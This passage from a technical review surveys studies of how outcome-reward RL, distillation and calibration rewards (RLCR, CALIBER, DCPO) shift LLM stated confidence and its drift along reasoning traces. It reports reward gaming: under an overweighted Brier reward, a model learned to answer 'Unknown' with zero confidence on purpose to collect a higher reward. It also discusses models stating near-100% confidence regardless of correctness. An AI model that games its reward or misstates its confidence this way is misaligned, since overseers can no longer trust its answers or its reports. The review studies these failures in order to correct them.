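| 14B | SuperGPQA | 40.7% → 41.4% | 0.386 → 0.378 | 79.3% → 79.2% |
| 14B | LiveBench | 58.7% → 62.7% | 0.265 → 0.222 | 85.2% → 84.9% |
| 32B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 65.7% → 51.3% | 0.240 → 0.183 | 89.7% → 69.6% |
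| 32B | GPQA Diamond | 62.6% → 63.6% | 0.217 → 0.174 | 84.3% → 81.0% |
| 32B | SuperGPQA | 48.1% → 50.4% | 0.352 → 0.298 | 83.3% → 80.2% |
| 32B | LiveBench | 73.3% → 84.7% | 0.152 → 0.074 | 88.5% → 92.1% |

In the 14B pair, the sum barely changes. If both models were overconfident throughout, reinforcement learning barely changed their stated confidence and improved calibration only by improving accuracy. This matches the earlier argument that an outcome reward neither raises nor corrects stated confidence, because it does not score it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found miscalibration both before and after training on right-or-wrong rewards and reaches a similar conclusion.

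In the 32B pair, accuracy on AIME fell by 14 points after reinforcement learning but calibration improved, so the model probably stated much lower confidence. Reinforcement learning did not consistently raise stated confidence in either pair.

#### Factual questions and abstention

On SimpleQA and FreshQA, two sets of factual questions, calibration error was highest in the models trained to imitate R1. In the 14B models on SimpleQA, it was 0.625 in the instruction-tuned version, 0.719 after imitation and 0.705 after reinforcement learning. In the 32B models, the figures were 0.623, 0.702 and 0.624.

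The number of questions the models declined to answer followed a similar pattern. Across both benchmarks, the 14B instruction-tuned model declined 1,136 questions, the imitation model 102 and the reinforcement-learning model 103. For the 32B models, the counts were 2,492, 76 and 63. The imitation models had therefore almost stopped abstaining before any reinforcement learning of their own. Binary rewards could still be an indirect cause, because R1 was trained with them and the imitation models may have copied its behavior. The imitation models also started from Qwen's base models, so the first step in each series compares two kinds of post-training rather than one model before and after a stage of training.

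#### More training on a model that already had GRPO

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through GRPO, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. They measured confidence on classification tasks by the probability of the chosen label. On the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The figures are averages over seven tasks.

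| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded" the reliability of confidence, but in the paper's table, calibration error fell under both and only DPO lowered AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error under GRPO to higher accuracy, which probably also explains the DeepCoder-14B result. Supervised fine-tuning did much better, but its training data included the question of whether an answer was correct, so the cross-entropy loss acted directly on the probabilities the researchers later measured.

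On TriviaQA, the starting model's confidence was usually close to 0 or 1. It gave 25% of its answers a confidence below 0.1 and only about 6% a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. After supervised fine-tuning, about 82% fell in that middle range. The extremes fit the commitment argument, but the starting model had been through several training stages, so the experiment cannot show that GRPO caused them.

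### A teacher that has seen the answer

Training can also raise confidence without any outcome reward. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, a teacher assigns probabilities to each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a version in which the teacher is the same model with extra information *z*, such as a correct solution. For a question *x* and a response *y*, training minimises

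$$\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,z)\bigr)$$

The sum includes the tokens that state confidence. A teacher that has the solution can justifiably write 99%, and the student learns to write 99% without having the solution, even though it might be right only 60% of the time on the digit problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested two distillation methods on Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, using science questions and tool-use tasks. Mean stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 11.8 percentage points. By their figures, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight, although they write that distillation widened it in almost all settings. For example, one method raised Qwen3-8B's confidence on science questions from 90% to 97% and its accuracy from 31% to 49%, narrowing the gap from 59 to 48 points.

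Confidence that barely varies between answers is clearer evidence of harm. On tool use, the same method brought Qwen3-8B's mean confidence to 99.6%. The chance that a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because most answers had nearly the same confidence.

The researchers then replaced the confidence figure in the training text, and in the teacher's extra information, with the student's measured success rate. On tool use, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence fell to 69.9%, within a percentage point of its accuracy, which did not drop. The student's stated confidence therefore depends largely on the figure it learns to copy. But the original Qwen3-8B already stated 97% confidence on average, so that figure did not create the overconfidence.

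The same study also trained the models with GRPO, and the results did not all follow the pattern in DeepCoder-14B. Calibration error fell in all four comparisons, but the sum of accuracy and calibration error did not always stay level. For OLMo-3 on science questions, the sum rose from 83% to 95%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence rose by 12 points, and it also became more accurate. For Qwen3-8B, the sum changed by less than two points on either task.

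### Movement within the trace

Only a few comparisons track a model's confidence as it reasons. The Martingale Score results of He and colleagues include DeepSeek V3, a general chat model, and DeepSeek R1, which had much more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Both were trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

| Domain | System prompt | V3 slope | R1 slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | None | 0.034 | 0.021 |
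| Forecasting | Critical-thinking | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| Forecasting | Prior-conforming | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| ChangeMyView | None | 0.116 | 0.050 |
| ChangeMyView | Critical-thinking | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| ChangeMyView | Prior-conforming | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenReview | None | 0.103 | 0.068 |
| OpenReview | Critical-thinking | 0.087 | 0.060 |
| OpenReview | Prior-conforming | −0.149 | 0.069 |

With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, R1's slope is closer to zero than V3's in all nine settings. In forecasting and on ChangeMyView, it averages about half of V3's. He and colleagues also found that R1's updates moved towards the truth more often than the other models' did. The difference in slopes counts against the simplest training explanation, that reinforcement learning just adds entrenchment, because R1's slopes should then have been steeper than V3's.

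Comparing V3 with R1 does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of drift, because V3's training also included some. Zeng and colleagues describe V3's post-training as supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and other data, followed by general reinforcement learning, and they note that R1 is not a direct continuation of V3. Some of V3's reasoning data may have come from an early R1 model, in which case V3 would have picked up some of R1's behavior. The comparison is therefore between two training recipes with different amounts of reinforcement learning, and both models showed entrenchment.

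The slopes also measure change per reasoning step, so the totals over a whole trace depend on its length. With no system prompt, R1 would spread beliefs as far apart as V3 over a whole trace if it wrote 1.6 times as many steps in forecasting, 2.2 times as many on ChangeMyView and 1.5 times as many on OpenReview. R1's advantage disappears in the debate experiments. Its slope there was further from zero than V3's in six of nine settings, although most of those slopes were not statistically significant.

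#### Forced answers in three types of model

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* measured models' confidence by forcing them to answer instead of using a judge. It compared instruction-tuned models, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) and models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The tasks covered common sense, law-school admission questions, short mysteries and graduate-level science.

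The models trained to imitate R1 gave a final answer that differed from their answer before the trace in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. Their credence in the final answer rose over the trace, often sharply near the end. The instruction-tuned models' credence usually stayed flat, and Qwen3-32B's did too, except on the science questions. QwQ-32B's credence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same.

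The steepest trajectories thus came from models that had no reinforcement learning of their own, and they included large gains in accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 19% of the time without a trace, no better than guessing, and 86% of the time with one. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B was right 87% of the time without a trace, so the imitation model probably had the relevant knowledge but could not use it when forced to answer at once. A random first guess among five options would differ from the final answer 80% of the time, however sound the later reasoning was, which inflates the 65% figure.

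Drift is easier to look for in the reasoning models, because their accuracy sometimes stayed level. Qwen3-32B was right on 85% of CommonsenseQA questions before the trace and 84% after it, and even the flat trajectories showed small rises in credence. Those rises could be drift, but the graphs track the answer the model finally chose, so some rise is likely even for a perfect reasoner.

A related experiment added a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion that a randomly chosen option was right. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning models' confidence in the hinted option was high from the start and stayed high. Some of the imitation models moved towards that option gradually as they wrote. Reinforcement learning may therefore be associated with earlier commitment to an answer, but it isn't necessarily the cause, since Gai and colleagues found premature confidence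 in base Qwen3 models too.

#### How predictable the next token is

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, controlled training more tightly. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct traces from a larger reasoning model, and another by on-policy distillation from that model. The third learned by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, plus a small bonus for keeping its token choices varied.

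Their confidence measure is the average negative log-probability of the 20 likeliest next tokens:

$$c=-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{v}\log p(v)$$

The value is high when one token dominates, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities. If all 20 tokens have a probability of 5%, the value is 3.0. If one token has 99% and the others share the remaining 1%, it is about 7.2. The value therefore measures how predictable the next token is, not the probability the model assigns to an answer. A rise along the trace does not violate the martingale property, because the measure does not track a claim fixed in advance.

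The researchers first checked whether this value, read before any reasoning, was higher for problems that the model went on to solve. The average AUROC was 0.594 for the starting model, 0.526 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after GRPO. Li and colleagues interpret the GRPO result as a weak sense of difficulty. On MATH500, though, the GRPO model's AUROC was 0.255, meaning that its first-token value tended to be higher for problems it failed to solve. The value therefore carried information about difficulty, and reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734.

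Along the trace, the three versions behaved differently on the AIME 2024 problems:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** Right traces had more predictable tokens than wrong ones for most of their length.
- **GRPO:** Right and wrong traces looked alike at the start, then separated quickly, with right traces more predictable.
- **On-policy distillation:** Right traces were more predictable early on, but wrong ones overtook them later.

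To test whether the signal was useful once traces were complete, the researchers took a vote among only the 10% of traces with the highest average value. Compared with a vote among all traces, this raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% after supervised fine-tuning and from 58.5% to 53.5% after distillation. By this measure, training on outcomes made it easier to tell correct completed traces from wrong ones, while training to imitate a teacher's token probabilities left some wrong traces with the highest confidence.

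### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found that training on verifiable outcomes produced extremely overconfident models and that supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration. Zeng and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated and found the reverse, with imitation models less well calibrated than their reinforcement-learning successors. Both results can hold. The first paper reports that the tokens giving the decision only extract the trace's conclusion and carry no information about confidence. A confidence number the model writes separately can still reflect doubts expressed earlier in the trace.

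The same distinction may reconcile Li and colleagues' GRPO result with Ballon and colleagues' finding that models ended up almost equally confident in right and wrong answers. Ballon and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the answer letter, whereas average token predictability also includes the hesitant passages before the conclusion.

Even for stated confidence, which model is better calibrated depends on how they are asked. When the models gave their confidence along with their answers on SimpleQA, R1's calibration error was 0.324 and V3's was 0.515. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate turn, R1's error rose to 0.551, making it worse calibrated than V3, whose error was 0.500.

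Differences between tasks explain other conflicting results. Yoon and colleagues found R1-Distill-Qwen-32B better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart on TriviaQA, where both models were usually right. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite on SimpleQA, where both were right less than 8% of the time. When a model is almost always wrong, it is well calibrated only if its confidence is very low, and a habit of answering every question hurts calibration. The models declined different questions, but this does not fully explain the result, because the imitation model was still worse calibrated on the questions that both attempted (0.640 against 0.591).

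Difficulty could also explain the contrast between GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. On easy problems, the most common answer is nearly always right, so any disagreement among traces looks like underconfidence. On harder problems, traces can agree on a wrong answer.

Calibration also varies between model families. In Xie and colleagues' tests of untouched models, calibration error on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, ranged from 0.016 for GLM-4 9B to 0.357 for Gemma 3 4B. Anyone comparing models from different families can therefore easily mistake a difference between developers' recipes for an effect of reinforcement learning.

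The choice of starting model is harder to correct for. Nakkiran and colleagues included true base models, but they measured confidence by sampling, which cannot show drift. Zeng and colleagues isolated a stage of reinforcement learning, but their starting models had already been trained to imitate R1, and they recorded stated confidence only at the end. Yu and colleagues came closer by forcing answers before and after training on an outcome reward, but their score does not show whether confidence rose faster than accuracy.

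## Experiments that change the reward

If a different reward changes how confidence moves during a trace, then training can control that movement, but this does not show that the original reward caused it. Suppose a developer adds a penalty for overconfidence, and the model's confidence in the digit problem no longer climbs from 60% to 95%. The penalty could have removed the climb whether it came from the original reward, fine-tuning or pretraining.

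The experiments on GRPO's division by the standard deviation and on length penalties avoid this problem because they switch a suspected cause on and off. Most other experiments add a remedy instead. They can still help identify causes if they report results for the model before and after ordinary training with an outcome reward, because that comparison doesn't involve the remedy.

### Rewarding confidence that builds during the trace

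Gai and colleagues tried to stop models from settling on an answer before they reason. To find traces where this happens, they use their eleven-point forced-answer probe to measure agreement with the final answer, then compute the rank correlation between agreement and position in the trace. The correlation is 1 if agreement rises at every point and near 0 if it has no trend. They call the confidence premature if the correlation is below 0.4.

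Premature confidence was associated with worse reasoning. The researchers had o3-mini check the individual claims in traces from two 32-billion-parameter models. On CommonsenseQA, traces with premature confidence contained 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 in the others. The difference was much smaller on GPQA (2.78 against 2.50). The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. For example, when asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, one model answered "go to jail" after writing that murder leads to jail rather than preventing it.

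The checker's judgements are not always convincing. In another example, the question is which idea a man might dislike. The model notes that he would favour one option and sensibly picks another, but the paper counts this as a contradiction.

#### Outcome rewards on Countdown

Gai and colleagues studied how premature confidence arises by training Qwen2.5-3B with a right-or-wrong reward on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524 with (467 + 524) − 55.

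Some checkpoints stopped reasoning and wrote only an equation. The researchers prompted one of these to explain its thinking and compared it with a checkpoint that normally wrote out its reasoning. Only 45% of the prompted checkpoint's traces had a correlation above 0.4, compared with 76% for the other checkpoint. The prompted checkpoint was also less accurate (59% vs. 98%), and its 100 traces contained more flaws (169 vs. 2).

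Premature confidence also appeared in a checkpoint that wrote long traces. There were flaws in 37% of the 83 traces with a correlation below 0.5, compared with 12% (2) of the other 17.

Gai and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards amplify premature confidence. They show that it can appear during such training, but they did not measure it from the starting model onwards, so it is unknown how much it grew. Ordinary training also produced both the checkpoint that skipped its reasoning and the one that reasoned step by step, so the reward alone does not determine which pattern a model develops.

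#### The shaping reward

Their remedy, progressive confidence shaping, changes the advantage of each response. During training, the researchers probe six points, from 0% to 100% of the trace, and draw ten forced answers at each. They record the share *c* that is correct, whereas the eleven-point probe records agreement with the model's own final answer. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i=A_i-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_k\,c_{i,k},\qquad w=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.1,\,-0.1,\,-0.3,\,-0.5)$$

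The weighted sum is the premature-confidence score. Training subtracts it, so a negative score earns a bonus.

| Share of correct forced answers at the six points | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.70 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

On a hard version of Countdown, with four numbers up to 30, accuracy was 19.1% after ordinary GRPO and 61.1% with shaping. With shaping, the average score fell from −0.018 to −0.298. The share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, and among correct traces it fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. The paper's appendix lists accuracy after ordinary GRPO on the hard version as about 30%, which would make the gain smaller but still large.

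Part of the fall in the score reflects higher accuracy, because a trace that never reaches the right answer scores 0. If only correct traces contributed and their shape had stayed the same, tripling accuracy would have lowered the score from −0.018 to about −0.06. The score fell much further than that, so correct answers also emerged more gradually.

The gain in accuracy also has two sources. The probe checks for the right answer, so a trace that reaches it but ends with a wrong one can still earn a bonus, which amounts to partial credit. When the researchers applied the shaping only to traces with a correct final answer, the gain was 24 points instead of 42. Discouraging early commitment therefore seems to help without partial credit, but it does not account for the whole improvement.

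On the hard version, with η at 0.01, the shaping term changed an advantage by at most 0.009. By comparison, when two of eight answers are right, ordinary GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 after dividing by the standard deviation. The shaping probably mattered most when all eight answers were right or all were wrong, because the ordinary advantage is then zero.

The ordinary model solved 19.1% of the hard puzzles in one attempt and only 24.0% in 128 attempts, while the shaped model solved 81.2% given the same 128 attempts. This fits the argument that outcome rewards make a model concentrate on one answer.

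The experiment shows that a reward can change the shape of a trajectory, but not that it can reduce drift. A flat trajectory has no drift, but this reward favours a rising one. A model that could solve a puzzle immediately would earn more by answering wrongly when interrupted early. The rise may not be an error, because it tracks correct answers. The researchers did not measure calibration, so they cannot say whether confidence rose faster than accuracy.

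#### Two factors, and models before training

Gai and colleagues propose that two factors determine how premature a model's confidence becomes. Reasoning utility is the gain in accuracy from building confidence gradually instead of committing early. They estimated it by training one model with the shaping reward and another with that reward's sign reversed, then comparing their accuracy. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model writes traces that build confidence gradually early in training. They estimated it from the score of an early checkpoint.

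One experiment compared four Countdown tasks in two pairs. The first two tasks had similar utility, and the one with higher accessibility ended with less premature confidence. The other two had similar accessibility, and the one with higher utility ended with less premature confidence. Low accessibility could therefore explain premature confidence on hard problems, even though these require reasoning. The evidence is thin because there are only two pairs, and because a task that the model rarely solves has a score near zero regardless of how the model's confidence changes as it reasons.

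Some premature confidence was present before this training. On chemistry questions, Gai and colleagues found that it was more common in larger Qwen3 models, rising from 1.7B to 4B to 8B. They describe all three as base models, but their training settings list Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B, and only the 4B model's name marks it as a base model. If the other two had already been post-trained, the differences could be due to training as well as size. A larger model also knows more chemistry, so it may be justified in favouring an answer from the start.

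### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward for stated confidence rather than for forced answers. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence *q*. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

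$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so honest confidence earns the most. The remaining *p*² is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model also does best by giving that answer. In the digit problem, where *p* is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0.24 for stating 95%.

RLCR still pushes the model to commit to one answer. On the ambiguous counting questions, the best policy is to answer 15 every time and state 70% confidence. Sampled confidence would still be 100%, but the stated confidence would be right.

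#### Results against ordinary training

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
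| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

A separate set of runs on mathematics gave a similar result. Calibration error was 0.39 in the base model, 0.26 after training on the outcome reward and 0.10 after RLCR. The two trained models were almost equally accurate.

The base model was badly overconfident before reinforcement learning, so the outcome reward did not create the problem, but it did make stated confidence more extreme. On HotpotQA, the base model's mean confidence was at most 93%, the sum of its accuracy and calibration error. After ordinary outcome-reward training, the Brier score equalled the share of wrong answers, 0.37, as it would if the model stated 100% every time. The trained model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50).

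This rise is unexpected under the earlier argument about unrewarded confidence, since an outcome reward puts no average pressure on a confidence figure written after the answer. Training can still change the figure indirectly. If it makes traces more decisive, a model that reads its own trace may produce a higher one. The ordinary run also included no prompt for a confidence figure during training, so the figure could have shifted as a side effect of other changes.

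The outcome-trained model still had some information about its errors. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), but the average probability of its answer tokens reached 0.72. The reporting hypothesis predicts this gap between internal and stated confidence. On mathematics, token probability was close to chance (0.52), but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.65.

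The improvement came mostly from the reward, not from extra reasoning about uncertainty. Prompting the outcome-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

RLCR also made confidence more coherent across samples. If a model gives several incompatible answers to one question, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%, but on other datasets they were often higher.

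#### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) seems to contradict Damani and colleagues. It argues that the gradient updates that raise accuracy fundamentally conflict with those that lower calibration error. Its method, DCPO, therefore trains reasoning and confidence with separate signals.

The two claims can both be true. Damani and colleagues' proof concerns the best possible policy, but two goals that share a best policy can still have conflicting gradients before the model reaches it. For example, suppose all eight responses in a group are right, but seven state 100% confidence and one states 60%. Under RLCR, the seven each earn 1 and the other earns 0.84. GRPO then gives the lower-scoring response a negative advantage and applies it to every token, including those in a sound derivation.

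This interference is limited because RLCR never rewards a wrong answer more than a right one. The reward lies between 0 and 1 for a right answer and between −1 and 0 for a wrong one.

The two goals would conflict if one number had to serve both, as sampled confidence would on the ambiguous counting questions. Having the model state its confidence separately removes that conflict.

In practice, changing the reward usually lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.3% on mathematics benchmarks after RLCR, 64.7% after DCPO and 64.2% after ordinary training. Calibration error was 0.145, 0.122 and 0.315, respectively. However, in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of the Brier term for a 7-billion-parameter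 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that better calibration tended to come with lower accuracy.

### Training confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR scores only one confidence estimate, at the end of the trace, so it cannot show how confidence changed. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) had models state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The first estimate should match the model's chance of solving the question, so *CALIBER* scored it against the success rate of all 32 responses to that question. It scored the second against whether that particular answer was correct. Both scores use squared error, and the reward also includes points for a correct answer and the right format.

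One study trained 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Its method had the lowest final calibration error of all the methods compared.

| Training | ECE, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format training only | 0.208 | 76.1% | 0.137 | 75.1% |
| Outcome reward | 0.211 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 82.6% |
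| CALIBER | 0.028 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 81.7% |

Training with the ordinary outcome reward again made stated confidence more extreme. The 30B model's mean confidence was at most 89% before this training, and its results afterwards match those of a model that states nearly 100% confidence on everything. Both starting models had already learned the response format through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this comparison cannot show where their initial overconfidence came from.

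Comparing the two confidence figures for each response can also reveal drift. If both are calibrated, each should average out to the accuracy, so the two averages should match. Finlay and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and weighting those averages by the shares of right and wrong answers gives the overall means.

| Dataset | 7B: accuracy | 7B: confidence before → after | 30B: accuracy | 30B: confidence before → after |
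|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 75% → 77% | 82% | 93% → 83% |
| GPQA | 38% | 52% → 43% | 58% | 89% → 59% |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 59% → 71% | 57% | 89% → 68% |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 37% → 35% | 5% | 88% → 45% |

The 30B model's confidence drifted predictably towards its accuracy, falling by 10 to 43 points on every dataset. Its starting confidence was close to 90% almost regardless of the question. On GPQA, starting confidence averaged 89.0% when the model went on to answer correctly and 88.8% when it did not. The 7B model's confidence drifted little on mathematics, but on TriviaQA it started slightly too low and ended too high.

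Rewarding honesty at both points therefore did not guarantee the martingale property. Finlay and colleagues attribute this partly to GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward among responses to the same question. Those responses share the same target for the opening confidence, so if their opening confidences are similar, their rewards are too, and GRPO gets little signal. To counter this, the team first trained the opening confidence alone, for 400 steps in the 7B model and 100 in the 30B model.

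They also swapped the targets to test whether the choice of targets matters. Calibration error was lower with the original targets on all three question-answering datasets, for both model sizes. For the 30B model, the swapped run also had a longer first stage (400 steps instead of 100), so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues went further and rewarded confidence at several points within the trace. A small activation probe estimates the chance of success at each point, and forcing the model to answer there shows how often it would succeed. Their reward, RLCM, increases with the gap between the probe's confidence at promising points and at unpromising ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an average calibration error of 0.091, compared with 0.130 for ordinary GRPO, and almost the same accuracy. RLCM also had lower calibration error at nearly every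 length where they cut the trace.

### Rewards that favour over- or underconfidence

Two rewards can both favour honest confidence and still penalise mistakes differently. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, arranged a series of rewards from those that are lenient towards overconfidence to those that are lenient towards underconfidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, four of them give these average losses compared with stating 60%:

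| Reward | Loss for stating 80% | Loss for stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Correctness plus Brier (as in RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

All but the first are proper, so a perfectly trained model would state 60% under any of those. The differences between them matter when training stops short of that optimum.

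Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards from across this range. They did not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so could have distorted the comparison. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and the bias generally shrank or reversed towards the other end of the range. The exception was Qwen3-4B on a difficult mathematics dataset, where many badly formatted answers affected the results. The other training conditions stayed the same within each comparison, so the reward influenced the confidence the models stated at the end. They did not measure how confidence changed during the trace.

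A poorly balanced reward can reduce accuracy. If the Brier term has twice the weight it has in RLCR, a model that has probability *p* of being correct and reports *p* as its confidence gets an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is below 0.5, so the model gets a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Qwen2.5-3B learned to do this on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when it was trained for correctness alone.

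Tan and colleagues also point out that DCPO's reward is not proper. It penalises the absolute distance between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without smoothing, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 at a stated confidence of 60%, but only 0.40 at 100%. Smoothing reduces this incentive to overstate confidence but doesn't necessarily remove it. So DCPO's good results can't come from a guarantee of honest confidence like the one Damani and colleagues proved for RLCR.

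### Confidence before calibration training

A reward can only reinforce confidence figures that the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, published in September 2026, examined which figures Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B wrote before any calibration training. The researchers sampled ten responses to each question in a mathematics dataset. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the figures were just as concentrated at the high end for wrong answers as for right ones.

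This makes the habit hard to unlearn. Let π*ᵢ* be the probability that the model writes figure *i*, *u*ᵢ the expected reward for that figure and *J* the average reward over all figures. The gradient for the figure's logit, the raw score that sets its probability, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose the true chance of being right is 60%, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 60% in the other. The gradient towards 60% is then about 25 times smaller than if the model stated the two figures equally often. In a group of eight responses, there is a 92% chance that none states 60%, so the group provides no direct evidence that 60% would earn a higher reward.

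Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced calibration error, but the model still reported only a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They also write that confidence did not get better at separating right from wrong answers during training, but their benchmark results are more favourable. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC was 0.719 in the starting model, 0.732 after ordinary training and 0.824 after RLCR. Changing the reward therefore corrected part of the problem, even though the confidence figures covered a narrow range.

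A supervised stage before reinforcement learning helped further. The researchers sampled the model's own responses and replaced each confidence figure with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's score (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then balanced the examples so that the model saw low, middle and high figures equally often. Adding this stage before RLCR reduced average calibration error on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC to 0.863.

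The study's starting models were off-the-shelf reasoning models, including an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, so they had already gone through post-training. Their high confidence therefore existed before calibration training, but it could have come from any earlier stage, possibly reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues' overconfident base model is better evidence of an inherited tendency.
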